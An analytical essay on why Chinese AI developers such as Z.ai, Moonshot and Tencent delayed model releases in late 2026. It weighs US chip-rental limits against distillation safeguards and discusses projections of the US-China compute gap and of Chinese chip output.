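
### The delays of November 2026

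In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, and the American rule restricting chip rentals abroad took effect on 19 November. Within days, several Chinese companies reported or forecast delays.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company missed that date, and that people familiar with the matter told Reuters the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion. The company says a new design lets this smaller model match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, it would be a good example of developers using skill to make up for a shortage of compute.

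Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. It has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the limits on advanced chips were an obstacle for every Chinese company because they reduced the amount of advanced computing power available to rent abroad or to build with. He said training would suffer and Tencent's next model might take longer, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). Tencent had been releasing a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months, as 凤凰网科技's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026) notes.

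Tencent expected delays even though its capital spending in the third quarter was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than six times as much as a year earlier. It was short of something it couldn't easily buy, rather than short of money. But Lau had a reason to blame outside limits, since he was explaining a quarter in which AI spending had reduced profits.

Other Chinese executives have also been pessimistic. Months before these delays, Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Alibaba said in November that its cloud business would grow more slowly over the following year, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). In all these reports, the companies and their insiders blame chips and distillation safeguards, and none mentions a lack of web text or researchers.

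### Which shortage caused the delays

The two causes are hard to separate because they began at about the same time. But the new rule can hardly explain why Z.ai missed its November date, since it took effect only that month and data centres that already served Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence. It could explain further delay. One of Reuters' sources blamed the missed date partly on distillation safeguards. Older chip limits may also have contributed, and large training projects often run late.

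Moonshot's forecast is better evidence about compute, because it describes what would happen if the company lost only its rented chips. But it comes from anonymous insiders and is about a complete cut-off, which the rule doesn't impose. A source also said that distillation safeguards had already slowed Moonshot's work, and that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

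The causes could become easier to tell apart in the coming months, because Moonshot trains on chips it rents abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. If the rental rule is the main cause, Moonshot should slow down more than Z.ai. If distillation safeguards matter more, both should slow down, and a company that relied less on distillation should keep its pace. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the two companies also differ in money, staff and plans.

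Beijing also contributed to the shortage by limiting imports of the H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell. A delay caused by too few chips is evidence that compute is scarce, whichever government caused the shortage, but it isn't always evidence about the effect of American controls.

The earlier results are even harder to interpret because, until the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers kept up while a large share of their compute was smuggled or rented. Showing that chips don't matter would require a case in which developers actually lacked them. DeepSeek and Moonshot showed that skilled teams can do well with less compute than their rivals, but not that they didn't need more.

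### What stricter enforcement would change

Rhodium Group projects a twelvefold American lead in compute for 2027 under strict enforcement, double the sixfold lead it starts from. If the American total stays the same, this means Chinese firms lose half their compute.

A loss of that size fits Moonshot's forecast. A company that loses half its chips needs about twice as long to train the same model, or it could stay on schedule by training a smaller one. In the second case, the lag formula implies that widening the compute gap from sixfold to twelvefold would put Chinese developers only two or three months further behind.

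The estimate of two or three months may be too low, because the formula covers only training compute. A company with half the chips also runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers. If AI systems start to do much of the research, the company can run fewer of those systems too. Ho expects this to matter more over the next few years, and thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

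Some analysts judge the controls by the size of the compute gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* presents the controls and American investment as two halves of a strategy to widen the absolute difference in computing power. By that standard, strict enforcement would clearly succeed in 2027. It is less certain how much a lead in compute produces a lead in useful AI, particularly for work that doesn't need the best model. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

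Rhodium Group's two scenarios are stricter controls and managed sales. It expects Washington to waver between them, partly because American officials worry about Chinese retaliation.

### How soon Chinese chips could help

Lau was more hopeful about the long run than about Tencent's next model. He expects all Chinese developers to rely on domestic chips eventually, and said these chips can already handle inference. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, added that Chinese chips run efficient models such as Hy4 flash well and process far more tokens than the company had thought possible a year earlier.

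Training a frontier model is much more demanding, and outside estimates of China's compute supply are low. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

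Huawei can raise output quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed very high production, rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's computing power would drop from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia would be selling many more chips and much faster ones.

Nvidia's best individual chips are also five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, according to Feith in *AI American Dream*. Feith argues for keeping the controls, but Epoch AI's figures also show a gap. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* did not expect a Chinese chip to match Nvidia's 2022 H100 until the last quarter of 2027.

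These forecasts could be wrong if China finds a way around its factories' shortage of the best machines or memory. Alibaba has said it will train its next model on Chinese chips. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, says companies are watching how soon such models appear and how they compare with models trained on Nvidia chips.
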